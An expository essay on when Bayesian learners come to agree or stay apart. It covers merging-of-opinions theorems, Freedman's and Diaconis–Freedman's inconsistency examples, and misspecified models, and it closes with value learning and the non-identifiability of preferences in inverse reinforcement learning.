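Getting 60 heads in 100 flips barely changes the distance between the two learners' beliefs, but more flips can drive them further apart. If the share of heads is still 60% after 1,000 flips, the doubter thinks there is less than one chance in a million that the coin is fair, while the believer is as sure as before that it is.

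Nielsen and Stewart call their change to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem mild, because P still rules out any finite data that Q rules out. Since even this change allows permanent polarisation, they think the theorem guarantees consensus only because it assumes absolute continuity.

A disagreement about what is possible can also spread to questions on which the learners had agreed. Suppose one learner is certain that a distant planet has water and another is certain that it doesn't. Both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to the planet, so both give probability 1/2 to the claim that the coin will land heads if the planet has water and tails if it doesn't. If the coin lands heads, the first learner's probability for this claim rises to 1 and the second's falls to 0, where they remain. In a milder version that Nielsen and Stewart discuss, the learners start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that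 the planet has water. The same flip moves their probabilities for the claim about the coin to 0.9 and 0.1, although later evidence could bring them back into agreement.

Here the learners' beliefs about one question diverge because they disagree about another. In earlier models, polarisation seemed to require a second question of this kind, but *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that Bayesian learners' beliefs can diverge on every question at once.

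### How common is incompatibility?

A prior over endless sequences of flips amounts to a list of forecasts, one for each possible history: the probability of heads on the first flip, on the second flip if the first was heads, on the second flip if the first was tails, and so on. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1997) considers what happens if these lists are filled in at random. In the simplest case, each forecast is drawn separately from all the values between 0 and 1. With probability one, two learners created this way are mutually singular and have no chance of merging, even weakly. Such a learner also has no chance of merging weakly with the true process, whatever it is.

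Failure to merge is "generic" in this sense, which also covers many other ways of drawing the lists. One sufficient condition is that, along every sequence of flips, the forecasts drawn for later and later histories don't bunch around particular values. This holds if each learner is certain of some fixed bias and the biases in the population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since the chance of drawing two learners with the same bias is zero. Another is that forecasts for distant times are nearly independent and keep varying. For example, if a separate coin toss sets each forecast to 1/3 or 2/3, two learners have a 50% chance of differing at each step, so they differ infinitely often.

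However, the conditions exclude populations whose members all learn from frequencies. If every learner has a Beta prior, like the sceptic and the optimist, all their forecasts approach the observed share of heads. After a long history, the forecasts bunch together and vary less and less, so neither condition holds. The theorem shows that following Bayes' rule isn't enough to make learners agree. It provides little evidence about how often real learners disagree, because people and machines don't choose their forecast for each history at random.

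In their earlier paper, Miller and Sanchirico warn more directly about intuition. With ten flips, a learner who gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability seems as open-minded as possible. But a learner who extends that prior to endless sequences is certain that the coin is fair and never changes a forecast. Miller and Sanchirico argue that absolute continuity seems harmless because people picture a short list of possibilities, where it requires only that nobody rules out an item that others allow. There are uncountably many endless sequences, so every prior must give some events probability zero, and the learners have to agree about which.

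### A disagreement that no finite data can reveal

Learners can disagree forever even when absolute continuity holds, if their probabilities are only finitely additive. These probabilities add up as usual over finite lists of mutually exclusive events, but not always over infinite ones.

Pomatto and colleagues construct an example that is easiest to follow with a fair coin. One learner is certain that the coin will stay fair forever. The other gives this a probability of 1/2, and gives the remaining 1/2 to the coin getting stuck at some point and showing only tails from then on. If the coin does get stuck, this learner gives each particular flip a probability of zero of being the one where it happens. Countable additivity rules this out, because the zeros would have to add up to 1, but finite additivity permits it.

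After any number of flips, the probability that the coin has already got stuck is still zero under the "stuck" hypothesis. The data are therefore as probable under this hypothesis as under "always fair", so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Both learners make the same forecast for the next flip, but the first gives probability 1 to heads appearing infinitely often and the second gives it 1/2. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future is 1/2 at every stage, which the consensus-or-polarisation law rules out for countably additive learners.

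A countably additive learner would have to give some dates positive probability. It might assign 1/2 to the coin sticking from the first flip, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. Heads on the tenth flip would rule out the first ten dates, leaving a total weight of 1/1,024 on the rest, so the learner's probability that the coin will ever stick would fall to about 0.1%.

Pomatto and colleagues also show that a finitely additive learner merges with every learner compatible with it exactly when its prior is not a mixture of two different accounts that give every finite history the same probability. The disagreement in the coin example never affects a forecast about any finite number of observations, so it matters much less in practice than the disagreement between the low and high learners.

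### How much must the learners share?

The philosopher John Earman suggested that a shared view of what has probability zero may be part of what makes a group of scientists a community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question. If a community is defined as people with compatible priors, its members' agreement is no evidence that real scientists have such priors. They also doubt that differing over which events have probability zero is a good measure of how radically people disagree. Two people who give an event probabilities of 0 and 0.000001 differ in this way, but two who give it 0.01 and 0.99 do not.

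The condition is easier to defend when the learners already agree on a type of model. Miller and Sanchirico accept that it is reasonable when the observations are independent and come from a single distribution with finitely many unknown parameters. This is true of the sceptic and the optimist. They disagree sharply about the coin's bias, but both assume that it has one, that it never changes and that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Most of the agreement they need comes from these assumptions, which they did not learn from the flips.

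Zaffora Blando uses statistical regularities to describe what learners must share. Suppose P and Q are learners whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and every sequence that is random for Q (it passes every algorithmic test of whether it is typical of what Q expects) is also random for P. Then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so Q is certain that their opinions will merge.

If P gives probability zero to some event to which Q gives more than 10%, the two learners disagree about which sequences are random. A program can search for lists of finite runs of data such that Q gives each list a total probability above 10%, while P gives the first list less than 1/2, the second less than 1/4, the third less than 1/8, and so on. Sequences that begin with runs from infinitely many of these lists fail a test of randomness for P. Yet Q gives these sequences a total probability of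 at least 10%, so some of them must be random for Q.

The result holds for several definitions of randomness, but not for weak 1-randomness, which is so loose that a sequence of fair coin flips can count as random without settling at 50% heads. Learners can agree on which sequences are random in this sense and still fail to merge. Agreement on which sequences are random under the stricter Martin-Löf definition is a stronger requirement than absolute continuity, so Zaffora Blando's theorem doesn't guarantee merging under weaker assumptions. It does answer part of Miller and Sanchirico's complaint by interpreting the condition as a requirement that learners expect the world to show compatible long-run patterns.

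No learner that runs on a computer can cover every sequence a computer can generate, so limiting the possibilities to those sequences does not provide a common list for everyone. A second program can run any such learner and always produce the symbol the learner rates less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner never gives more than an even chance to the symbol that comes next. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem only because no program can compute it.

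So absolute continuity is a strong assumption if it has to hold between a learner and every possible rival, but it is easy to satisfy for any particular rival the learner has thought of. Suppose the low learner had started with a mixture that put 99% of the weight on its own prior and 1% on the high learner's. The high learner's prior would then have been absolutely continuous with respect to this mixture. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the weight on the high learner's prior would have risen to 99.7%, and the low learner's forecast probability of heads on the next flip would have been about 0.70.

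## Can a learner that rules nothing out still be led astray by data?

The low learner could have added the high learner's prior to its own only if it had thought of the high learner. A more general precaution is to use a prior with full support, which gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis. A neighbourhood of a hypothesis is the set of all hypotheses within some small distance of it. A learner with such a prior may give each exact hypothesis probability zero, but it never rules out a whole neighbourhood.

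Ideally, the learner's prior is consistent. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior probability of each neighbourhood of the hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, with probability one.

### When covering everything is enough

In the late 1940s Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent at every truth except for a set to which the prior itself gives probability zero. The main condition is that different hypotheses predict different data, which is called identifiability. Under the learner's own prior, its probability for any claim is a martingale, so it must settle. Unlimited data is enough to identify the true hypothesis, so the probability settles at 1 if the claim is true and at 0 if it is false.

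The guarantee can be empty, because the learner's prior determines which exceptions count as negligible. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes a learner who starts certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time. This prior is consistent only at that bias, but Doob's theorem still holds because the learner gives all other biases probability zero.

Full support gives a better guarantee when the observations are independent and have finitely many possible outcomes, like rolls of a die. A prior is then consistent at exactly those hypotheses whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability, so a prior with full support is consistent everywhere. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, strengthened this result for groups of learners. If every learner gives at least a certain weight to each reasonably large region,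 then for every sequence of rolls, all their posteriors concentrate near the observed frequencies.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to well-behaved models with finitely many parameters. If the prior has a smooth, positive density near the truth, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the best estimate from the data, with a width proportional to 1/√n. This curve doesn't depend on the prior, so two learners who meet the condition end up with nearly the same posterior, as the sceptic and the optimist did with their coin.

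### A prior that covers everything and settles on a wrong answer

The answer changes when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin that has a 1/4 chance of landing heads until it does, writes down the number of tosses, and starts again. The number 1 comes up 25% of the time, and the average is 4. A learner sees only the numbers and tries to work out how probable each one is.

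The learner gives about 99% of its prior to the distribution that a coin with a bias of 3/4 would produce. It spreads the rest over all distributions that have a largest possible number and give every number a rational probability. The total weight is 10⁻² for distributions whose largest number is 1, 10⁻⁴ for those where it is 2, 10⁻⁸ for 3 and 10⁻¹⁶ for 4, and the exponent keeps doubling.

This prior has full support, because distributions with a largest number can come arbitrarily close to any distribution on the positive integers. For example, cutting the true distribution off at 26 changes no event's probability by more than 0.0006. But the data keeps ruling these distributions out. When a 27 appears, every distribution that stops at 26 or earlier drops to probability zero, and the remaining distributions with a largest number started with far less weight. The 3/4 coin is never ruled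 out, because it gives every positive integer some probability.

| Numbers seen | Typical largest number | Prior weight of the distributions not yet refuted | Probability of the data under the 3/4 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 100 | 18 | 10⁻²⁶²'¹⁴⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁹³ |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10⁻⁶⁷'¹⁰⁸'⁸⁶⁴ | about 10⁻¹'⁹³¹ |

The 3/4 coin explains the data very badly. On average, each number is about nine times as probable under the true distribution. But the other surviving distributions have so little combined prior weight that the coin would keep nearly all the posterior probability even if each of them gave the data probability 1. The learner therefore becomes certain that 1 comes up 75% of the time, although it comes up only 25% of the time in the data. This doesn't violate Doob's theorem, because the learner gave the exact true distribution a prior probability of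 zero.

Giving the 3/4 coin less initial weight would not help. If its weight were cut to one in a million and the weight removed went to the distribution that always produces 1, the first number above 1 would rule out that distribution, and the learner would still come to favor the 3/4 coin.

This is a simple version of a construction by the statistician David Freedman. His 1963 paper, *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that it works for any wrong answer. Suppose the true distribution gives infinitely many numbers positive probability. Then for every other distribution, there is a prior that gives positive probability to each neighbourhood of the truth but still leads the learner, with probability one, to converge on that other distribution. Freedman attributed this to prejudice about the tails, the probabilities of very large numbers. The learner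 has always seen only finitely many numbers but must draw conclusions about all of them.

### How exceptional are such priors?

Freedman's second result, from 1965, is that consistency is rare in a topological sense. A set is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood that doesn't intersect the set, and a meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) states that the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the prior is consistent at that truth form a meagre set among all such pairs. Belot concludes that all priors outside some meagre set have full support and are consistent only at a meagre set of truths.

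But good priors exist for this problem. One of them, called stick-breaking, gives the number 1 a random fraction of the total probability, gives 2 a random fraction of what remains, and so on. If the fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the prior is consistent at every distribution on the positive integers. A learner with definite opinions about the first million numbers can keep those opinions and use stick-breaking for the rest. In this way a consistent prior can approximate any prior as closely as the learner likes, including the bad one above.

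Many Bayesians replied to Freedman that nobody would use such a prior. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) responded in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* by showing that a more ordinary prior can be inconsistent. It mixes a stick-breaking prior with a single distribution that has its own positive weight. Statisticians use priors of this form to test a theory, since using one amounts to believing that either the theory is exactly right or almost anything could be.

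### Finding the centre of noisy measurements

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example is the everyday task of estimating an unknown value from noisy measurements. Each measurement is the true value plus an error, and the errors are distributed symmetrically around zero, but the shape of their distribution is otherwise unknown. The learner puts a normal prior on the true value and a Dirichlet prior on the shape of the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is a standard choice that spreads weight around a template curve, in this case the Cauchy curve, which resembles a normal curve with much heavier tails.

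A Dirichlet prior considers only distributions that put all their probability on separate points. When no two measurements are equal, it can end up treating the errors as if they came from the template itself. The learner then picks the centre θ at which a Cauchy curve fits best, which means that it minimises the average of

log(1 + (x − θ)²)

over the measurements x. Suppose the true value is 0 and nearly all measurements fall close to −2 or +2, half on each side. At θ = 0 the average is ln 5, or 1.61. At θ = √3 and θ = −√3, it is only ln 4, or 1.39. Each measurement therefore favours the two wrong centres over the right one by a factor of 5/4 on average, which comes to about five billion after 100 measurements.

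Random imbalances between the two sides determine which wrong centre the estimate lands near. With a large sample, it is near +√3 about half the time and near −√3 the other half, and it keeps switching as data arrives. Diaconis and Freedman proved this for smooth error curves with one highest peak in the middle and a lower peak on each side. The plain average of the measurements would find the centre, and so would a Bayesian who used a normal curve as the template. Two statisticians who differ only in their choice of template can therefore see the same data and never agree on the centre.

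Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They advised statisticians to test a prior on imaginary data before using it, and to revise it if the resulting posterior looks unreasonable. In a comment printed with their paper, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior, which he considered a poor choice for this problem.

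### Schwartz's condition

In the mid-1960s Lorraine Schwartz showed that these failures are prevented if, for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth is below δ. Relative entropy, the average log ratio used earlier to measure forecast errors, here measures how close a hypothesis is to the truth.

The learner with the 3/4 coin fails this test. A distribution that stops at 26 is very close to the truth by most measures, but its relative entropy from the truth is infinite, because the truth sometimes produces a 27. The Dirichlet prior fails too, because distributions on separate points assign zero probability to the values that continuous measurements take.

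If the condition holds, the likelihood of hypotheses within δ of the truth is lower than that of the truth by a factor of only about e^(δn) after n observations. For hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood of the truth, this factor grows at some fixed exponential rate. If δ is chosen below that rate, the nearby hypotheses eventually outweigh the distant ones, however little weight they had at the start.

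The condition also limits errors of prediction. If the hypotheses within δ of the truth have a total weight of w, then over n observations

total expected error ≤ ln(1/w) + δn

where error is relative entropy, as in the fixed allowance for a learner whose list includes the truth. With w at one in a million and δ = 0.001, the total is at most 13.8 + 0.001n, so the average error per observation falls to 0.001 or less. Because the condition covers every δ, the average error goes to zero.

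Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the Dirichlet prior with a normal template shows. It also guarantees only weak consistency, in which the learner gets the probabilities of ordinary intervals right but may be wrong about the finer shape of the distribution. Barron constructed an example of this in 1988, in which the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its probability on smooth curves, with very little near the uniform one. The other half is on choppy distributions, which divide the interval into many equal pieces and have a density of 2 on half of them and zero on the rest.

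After n observations, the data have ruled out all but about one in 2ⁿ of the finest choppy distributions. But each remaining one makes the data 2ⁿ times as probable as the truth does, so the two factors nearly cancel. The posterior therefore keeps shifting back to the choppy distributions, although each is a total variation distance of 1/2 from the truth. The learner's forecasts are affected much less, because the choppy distributions average out to a uniform one.

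Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, studied what such a failure requires in models where no hypothesis can beat the truth by more than a fixed factor per observation. If Schwartz's condition holds and the learner still fails, the posterior must keep returning to hypotheses that fit the data better than the truth by some factor e^(γn) after n observations, and the prior weight of those hypotheses must be close to e^(−γn). With less weight they would not affect the posterior, and with more they would make the data more probable on average than is possible when the data come from the truth. Bariletto and Walker argue that only someone who already knew the truth could build such a prior, so the problem should not worry practitioners.

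In *Consistency of Bayes Estimators of a Binary Regression Function*, Coram and Lalley studied a natural prior for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number between 0 and 1. Under this prior, the chance of "yes" is a step function of the number, with a random number of jumps and random heights. They proved that the prior is consistent at every true function except possibly the one where the chance is 1/2 everywhere and the outcomes are pure noise.

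When functions have far more jumps than there are observations, almost every observation falls in its own stretch between jumps, so on average these functions give every outcome a probability of 1/2. That is the correct probability if the data are pure noise. A flat function's value has to be estimated from the data, so the average likelihood of flat functions is lower by a factor that grows slowly with n. If the prior's weight on very jumpy functions shrinks even more slowly, the learner comes to believe in a wildly jumping function when the truth is flat. The balance that Bariletto and Walker describe arises here without being designed, but only when the true function is flat at 1/2 and the prior strongly favours complexity. As in Barron's example, the forecasts stay close to correct.

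### When every hypothesis is wrong

Schwartz's condition requires hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. Often a learner has none, and statisticians then call its model misspecified. The low learner, which allowed only biases up to 0.5 for a coin with a bias of 0.7, still settled on 0.5, the best bias available to it. But Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, showed that a learner can fail to settle on the best hypothesis it has.

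Grünwald and Langford's learner chooses among classifiers, which are rules that label each example 0 or 1. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the learner assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same for every example. This is a common way to turn classifiers into probability models, but the assumption is false in their problem because some examples are harder than others.

In a simplified version, 60% of examples are hard. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of all examples. Infinitely many bad classifiers label every easy example correctly and guess at random on the hard ones, so each is wrong 30% of the time. After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, roughly one bad classifier in 2⁶⁰⁰ has guessed every hard example correctly.

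Minimum description length, one of the learning methods Grünwald and Langford studied, picks the classifier that allows the shortest description of the labels. The description first identifies the classifier, using a number of bits that depends on its prior probability, and then lists its mistakes. With one of their priors, identifying the lucky classifier takes about 620 bits, and it has no mistakes to list. Listing the good classifier's 200 mistakes takes about 717 bits, so the method picks the lucky one. With more examples, that classifier will make mistakes, but by then another from further down the list will have matched the labels by chance for longer. The method's error rate on new examples stays at 30% forever.

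With other proportions of hard examples, the gap can be larger. When the best classifier errs on 20% of examples, the one chosen by this method can err on almost 36%, as can the classifier with the highest posterior probability. A full Bayesian learner, which averages over all classifiers, can keep erring on almost 26%, and Grünwald and Langford suspect the true figure is also 36%. They also proved an upper limit on the full Bayesian learner's long-run error. For example, if the best classifier errs 1% of the time, the learner errs at most about 8% of the time.

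The prior over classifiers doesn't cause this result, which holds even if the best classifier is drawn at random from that prior. Another method uses the same prior to calculate an upper bound on each classifier's true error rate, then picks the classifier with the lowest bound. Its error rate approaches the best possible on every problem. Two learners with the same data and the same prior over classifiers can therefore differ permanently because they use different learning rules.

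### Are Bayesians bound to be overconfident?

Belot argues that results like Doob's are an embarrassment for Bayesians. A Bayesian must be certain of converging to the truth, even on problems where failure is typical in the topological sense.

Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and has to judge whether the 1s will ever stop. It gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin, which never stops producing 1s. It gives the other 1/2 to a fair coin that produces only 0s after some last 1, with a probability of 1/2 that the last 1 is in position 1, 1/4 that it is in position 2, and so on. Now suppose that the 1s appear in positions 10, 30, 90, 270 and so on, each three times as far along as the one before. Just before position 30, the learner gives a probability of 99.9% to the 1s eventually stopping. The 1 at position 30 reduces this to about three in a billion. A similar reversal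 happens at each later 1, so the learner never settles on the correct answer, that the 1s go on forever.

The learner gives the sequences that cause such endless switching a total probability of zero, as Doob's theorem requires. Yet these sequences form a residual set. In a game where two players take turns adding a block of digits to a sequence, a set of sequences is residual exactly when the second player can always force the result into it. Here the second player can, on each turn, add 0s until the learner thinks the 1s have probably stopped, then add a 1. Belot proves that the same is true of any learner if further data could always move its probability to either side of 1/2 on a question of this kind.

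In reply, Adam Elga pointed out that the certainty depends on countable additivity. A learner that gives it up can expect to fail. The learner that thought a coin might get stuck at some point, but not at any particular flip, knows in advance that no data will change this opinion. Huttegger replied that the theorem implies less arrogance when it is applied to finite data. After enough observations, a learner can be nearly certain that it is close to the truth, but at any given time it may still allow some chance that it is far off.

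Jessica Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues objected to the topological standard. In the game above, the second player could also push the share of 1s above 99% and then below 1% on every turn. So the share of 1s never settles in a topologically typical sequence. A learner who treated residual sets as probable would have to be certain, before seeing any data, that no coin has a stable long-run frequency.

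This is a strong reply to the claim that we should expect learners to fail. Meagre sets can have probability one and residual sets probability zero, so neither Freedman's theorem nor Belot's gives the chance that a real learner will fail. But the reply doesn't make Doob's theorem more reassuring to anyone other than the learner, because the learner who believed in the 3/4 coin was also certain of finding the truth.

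### Two learners with full support

Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent at every truth exactly when a Bayesian with any other prior is certain that their forecasts will merge with those of a learner who has that prior. This kind of merging is weaker than the kind in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and can occur even when the priors are mutually singular.

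Without consistency, full support in both priors doesn't guarantee that two learners will come to agree. Suppose a second learner has the same prior as the one with the 3/4 coin, except that its favourite coin has a bias of 9/10. Both priors have full support, and both learners see the numbers produced by the coin with a bias of 1/4. One becomes certain that 1 comes up 75% of the time, and the other that it comes up 90% of the time. The gap of 15 percentage points never closes, and both learners remain far from the true figure of 25%. A third learner with the stick-breaking prior would find the truth. At the start, each of the other two would have been certain that it would come to agree with this third learner.

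If both priors meet Schwartz's condition at the truth, the average error of each learner's forecasts goes to zero, and so does the expected fraction of times that their next forecasts differ by more than any fixed amount. The learners may still believe different hypotheses. For example, a learner with Barron's prior could make nearly the same forecasts as one who knew the distribution was uniform.

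## Can learners who predict alike still hold different values?

Hypotheses that predict the same data are not identifiable, so two learners can make the same forecast for every observation and still disagree forever about what produces the observations. A learner's actions often depend on what it believes about that hidden cause, or about what somebody wants, so learners who agree on forecasts may still act differently.

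### Two readings of the same signals

Suppose a well is either safe or contaminated, and two learners keep testing it with strips that turn blue or red. Blue is supposed to mean safe, but the label may be wrong. If every strip turns blue, the well may be safe and the strips always right, or it may be contaminated and the strips always wrong. Both accounts predict the same results, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an abstract version of this example, in which a state A with signals of accuracy 1 and a state B with signals of accuracy 0 predict the same data.

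The same problem arises if the strips are sometimes wrong. If 75% of strips turn blue in the long run, the well may be safe and the strips 75% accurate, or contaminated and the strips 25% accurate. A learner that watches long enough ends up with

odds on "safe" = prior odds × (prior density at accuracy 75%) ÷ (prior density at accuracy 25%)

where the density measures how much probability the learner first put near each accuracy. Everything on the right comes from the prior. The data only determine the accuracies at which to read off the densities.

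Economists often assume that the learners know the accuracy. If both know it is 75%, a blue share of 75% proves the well is safe, a share of 25% proves it is contaminated, and the learners come to agree. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked whether the learners still come to agree if they are only nearly sure of the accuracy.

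In a case like theirs, a hopeful learner starts with a probability of 2/3 that the well is safe, and a wary learner starts with 1/3. Each is 99% sure that the accuracy is within half a percentage point of a particular value, which is 75% for the hopeful learner and 77% for the wary one. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%.

| Long-run share of blue strips | Hopeful learner's probability of "safe" | Wary learner's probability of "safe" |
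|---|---|---|
| 77% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 25% | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 23% | 67% | under 0.1% |

When the share is 75%, the hopeful learner sees what it expected and concludes that the well is safe. The wary learner expected a different share, so it decides that the strips carry no information about the well and keeps its starting probability. In every row, at least one of them fails to learn, and the gap never falls below a third. Their forecasts of future strips still merge, because neither learner rules out any accuracy and so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies.

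Before the first test, each learner is about 99% sure that it will find out whether the well is safe, and just as sure that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in any model where the learners know what the signals mean, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about those meanings can make both nearly certain of lasting disagreement.

People discount evidence that is too surprising, much as a learner would dismiss 75% because it expected 77%. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal help a candidate for promotion, and five help more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what they had heard about the journal.

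How much disagreement remains depends on how quickly each learner's density falls away from its favourite accuracy. If it falls like a normal curve, the learners still come to agree as the doubt shrinks. If it falls more slowly, like one over the square of the distance, some disagreement remains. Suppose both learners start at even odds in this slower case. With favourite accuracies of 60% and 90%, their final probabilities differ by about 26 percentage points, but with 75% and 77% they differ by only about 0.15 points. The lasting gap between learners with nearly identical views therefore depends on the sharp edges in the example.

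The learners' opinions may also stay close for a while before they separate, and with small enough doubt this period can be arbitrarily long. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' calculations, with doubts of about one part in a thousand, the expected disagreement shrinks at first, then begins to grow quickly after about 30 observations.

Such a disagreement affects what the learners do. Suppose the hopeful learner could buy the well from the wary one, and a safe well is worth 1 and a contaminated one 0. Buying at once for 1/3 gives the buyer an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If the buyer waits, it expects to learn the truth while the seller still asks 1/3, and it can then buy only if the well is safe. Its expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/9, so it waits. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in the model without doubt, the trade happens immediately.

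### Goals that no evidence touches

The dispute about the well is still about a fact, and a laboratory could settle it. A learner's goal may not be a belief at all. Suppose an agent's designers give it a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

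As with the farmer and the roofer, evidence changes only the probabilities. If two agents' forecasts have merged but one's utility function is the negative of the other's, the best action for one is the worst for the other. Better shared evidence only helps each work against the other more accurately.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues that no argument would persuade every possible mind, so argument may also fail where evidence does. Suppose a transistor in an artificial mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind whose transistor outputs −3 volts instead. Both minds obey the laws of physics, and nothing in the argument can force the second to behave like the first. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". He adds that removing every assumption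 from a mind to make it a neutral judge would leave something that no argument could persuade, like a rock.

Yudkowsky applies this to factual questions too. After drawing four red balls and one white from a barrel, a learner with a uniform prior gives red a probability of 5/7 on the next draw. Another learner, with a Beta(2, 14) prior, also follows Bayes' rule but gives red 2/7. Their disagreement shrinks with more draws, and after 400 red balls and 100 white, their probabilities are 0.80 and 0.78. But more draws would not bring two agents with opposite utility functions any closer in what they value.

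The argument shows only that an unpersuadable mind could exist, not how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically normal human. A commenter on the post hoped that an AI that knew a lot about human moral opinion could work out which opinions were correct. Yudkowsky asked in reply what code the AI would run to make that judgement, and where the code would come from. On this view, an AI can improve on its designers' ethics only if it starts with some way of telling what counts as an improvement.

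The commenter's proposal does suggest another design. The agent could aim to give people what they want, rather than pursue a fixed goal, and treat what they want as an unknown fact. Its values would then depend on its beliefs, so the theorems about learning would apply to its values too, provided that people with different wants produce different data.

### Working out what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their actions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that economists independently developed much the same methods. Both fields describe the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. They also assume a rule for how people turn rewards into choices, usually that people choose well apart from random variation.

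Even if that assumption is correct, behaviour doesn't fix the reward exactly. For example, we could give every place on a walk a number, and add to each step's reward the number of the place the walker enters minus the number of the place they leave. If home has 0, a bridge 5 and the shop 0, walking onto the bridge adds 5 and walking off it subtracts 5. These changes cancel over any walk from home to the shop, so they don't affect the choice of route. Changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, for a standard model of noisy choice, behaviour in a single known environment leaves this ambiguity "regardless of how rich the data is". According to Rawat and Rust, watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward except for an added constant.

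Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked when such ambiguity matters. They count a source of data as good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to find the best behaviour in the environment that produced the data, neither potential shaping nor the ambiguity left by most common sources of data changes the result.

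A list of perfectly consistent comparisons is an exception. Someone who always picks an apple over a banana and a banana over a cherry has revealed a ranking, but not whether they would swap a banana for a coin toss between an apple and a cherry.

Mistakes can fill this gap. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people err more often when the options are closer in value:

ln(chance of choosing X ÷ chance of choosing Y) = β × (value of X − value of Y)

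where β measures how reliable the person is. Someone who picks tea over coffee 88% of the time values tea more by 2/β. Someone who picks it every time shows only that tea is better. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the noise really has this form.

People who are still learning what they like reveal less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices, on average, become as good over time as the best fixed way of behaving. In general, an observer can infer only this person's favourite action in each situation, not how the other actions rank.

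A reward function that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose an action leads to a park or a museum with equal chances, and someone's behaviour shows that the action is worth 5 on average. The park may be worth 10 and the museum 0, or the reverse, and the difference doesn't matter while the chances stay equal. If the chance of the park rises to 90%, the action is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on where an action leads, this kind of ambiguity can leave an action's value completely undetermined wherever its consequences have changed. They add that if most situations in the new environment never came up before, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

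### One behaviour, five accounts

Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into choices. People don't choose perfectly, though, and their mistakes are not just random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat the rule for choosing as a second unknown, which they call the planner:

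behaviour = planner applied to reward

The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming it already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer only has to work out how to split that behavior into a planner and a reward.

Suppose Nadia sets an alarm every evening so that she can go running, and every morning turns it off and sleeps in. At least five accounts fit:

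| Account | What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | To set the alarm and to run | Does what she wants in the evening, but sleeps in whatever she wants | Get her out of bed |
| Fully rational | To set the alarm and to sleep in | Always does what she wants | Let her sleep |
| Anti-rational | To leave the alarm off and to run | Always does the opposite of what she wants | Leave the alarm off and get her out of bed |
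| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same things whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| Weak-willed, reversed | To leave the alarm off and to sleep in | Does the opposite of what she wants in the evening, and sleeps in whatever she wants | Leave the alarm off and let her sleep |

All five accounts predict the same evenings and mornings, so no number of further days would favour one over another, though most people would pick the weak-willed account. The accounts also fail Skalse and colleagues' test, because someone who wants to help would act differently depending on which one they accepted.

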